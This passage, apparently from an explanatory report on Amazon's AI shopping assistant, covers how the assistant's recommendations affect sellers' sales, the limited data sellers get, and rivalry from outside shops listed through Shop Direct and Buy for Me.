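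Suppose the market leader's backpack ranks second in search results. It keeps that advantage when shoppers simply search for "backpack", because those searches still mostly bring up a list. Its position is less secure when shoppers ask questions. In the audit, the assistant picked about one in four products from the organic top ten, although a market leader's product would probably do better.

The leading backpack can keep its sales even if most answers leave it out. If 1,000 shoppers see it in a list and 5% buy it, it makes 50 sales. If the assistant recommends it to only 250 of them and 20% buy it, it also makes 50. In this example, the leader sells as many as before if a recommendation is four times as likely as a listing to lead to a purchase, but nobody seems to have published that ratio for Amazon. The leader is weakest on specific questions about cycling, hiking or school, where a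 specialised rival may be a better answer. For general questions, its reviews and reputation should still help. Blyskal doubts that any "hack" would let a newcomer outrank DeWalt for power tools.

The optimistic argument therefore applies better to an established small brand with several hundred good reviews and a place on the second page than to a new product. There is little direct evidence, and Fang and colleagues' results by seller size were mostly inconclusive.

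### What sellers can see of their standing

In summer 2026, Modern Retail reported that sellers had "little to no data" on how much traffic they received from Alexa for Shopping. Amazon's search reports track shoppers from seeing a product to buying it, but they are designed for search results and do not show how often the assistant considered a product and left it out.

Access to the Search Query Performance report is also uneven. AMALYTIX, which sells software for Amazon sellers, says the report is available to sellers who represent a brand in Amazon's Brand Registry. As of October 2026, it was not available in Vendor Central, the system for companies that sell wholesale to Amazon.

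Advertisers get more data. Amazon Ads promises to track its advertisements in the assistant from the first view to the purchase. However, the report on sponsored prompts lists only those that have received a click, according to TheAlfi, so a prompt that many shoppers saw and ignored could be missing. Sellers may still learn more from a paid prompt than from an unpaid recommendation, which gives them a reason to advertise even if they only want the data.

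*Pet Brands Must Win Amazon AI Discovery*, an article by the marketing agency Netpeak, cites estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb of how often the assistant led people to product pages. There were about six times as many of these views in May 2026 as in June 2025. They peaked in December, so most of the growth came before the new search bar. The data cover only US desktop computers and don't show the assistant's share of all product views.

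Counting clicks can also miss much of AI's influence. In Similarweb's study of people who bought MacBooks from five retailers, including Amazon, about 2% of visits came directly from AI services. Yet around 29% of buyers had a related conversation with an AI chatbot in the half hour before they bought. Some of them had probably already chosen a laptop, so 29% is not the share of sales that AI caused.

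Envision Horizons has released a test version of a tool that tracks how clients' products appear in AI answers. Amazon could provide much better figures because it has the answers, but its recent tools for sellers focus on other tasks. *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant* (Westmoreland, 2026) describes software that monitors stock, prices and account health around the clock. The software can also suggest improvements to a listing when a seller asks how a product is doing.

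### Competition from shops outside Amazon

Sellers on Amazon also have to compete with products that Amazon doesn't stock. Shop Direct, which Amazon launched in February 2025, shows products from other retailers' websites and sends shoppers there to buy them. For some of these products, a feature called Buy for Me places the order for the customer.

Alexa for Shopping includes both Shop Direct and Buy for Me. PPC Land reports that Shop Direct covered more than 100 million products from over 400,000 merchants by March 2026. Buy for Me covered about half a million products in November 2025, so shoppers probably still have to visit another website to buy most Shop Direct products.

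Because Shop Direct is for products missing from Amazon's store, it mainly adds alternatives rather than cheaper offers for the same item. The seller of the cycling backpack could now face a specialist brand that sells only through its own website. One more rival makes little difference on a page of 50 products, but it takes a fifth of the places in an answer with five.

The outside shop may also have lower costs. At the 15.6% commission in Yu's model, a seller on Amazon would pay $12.48 on an $80 backpack. If Amazon charged the outside shop less, the shop could price a similar bag lower, although it would have to pay for its own website and delivery.

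Many of these merchants didn't ask to take part. eWeek's *Amazon’s AI Shopping Tool Faces Retailer Backlash Over Website Scraping* reports that Amazon's software copied product details from other websites without permission, sometimes with errors. TechRound reports that some retailers found out only when customers mentioned Amazon links or orders arrived from unfamiliar email addresses. Retailers can ask Amazon to remove their products, but only after the listings appear. Amazon replied that the information was public and that the feature helps businesses reach more shoppers.

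Since 11 March 2026, merchants have also been able to send Amazon their stock and prices through outside data services, according to EcomCrew's *Amazon's Shop Direct Expansion Catches Sellers Off Guard*. This should reduce errors for those who want to take part. Forrester says most brands may feel they have to send this information, even if they had decided not to sell on Amazon. How much business this takes from Amazon's existing sellers will depend on how often the assistant recommends outside products, a figure Amazon has not published.
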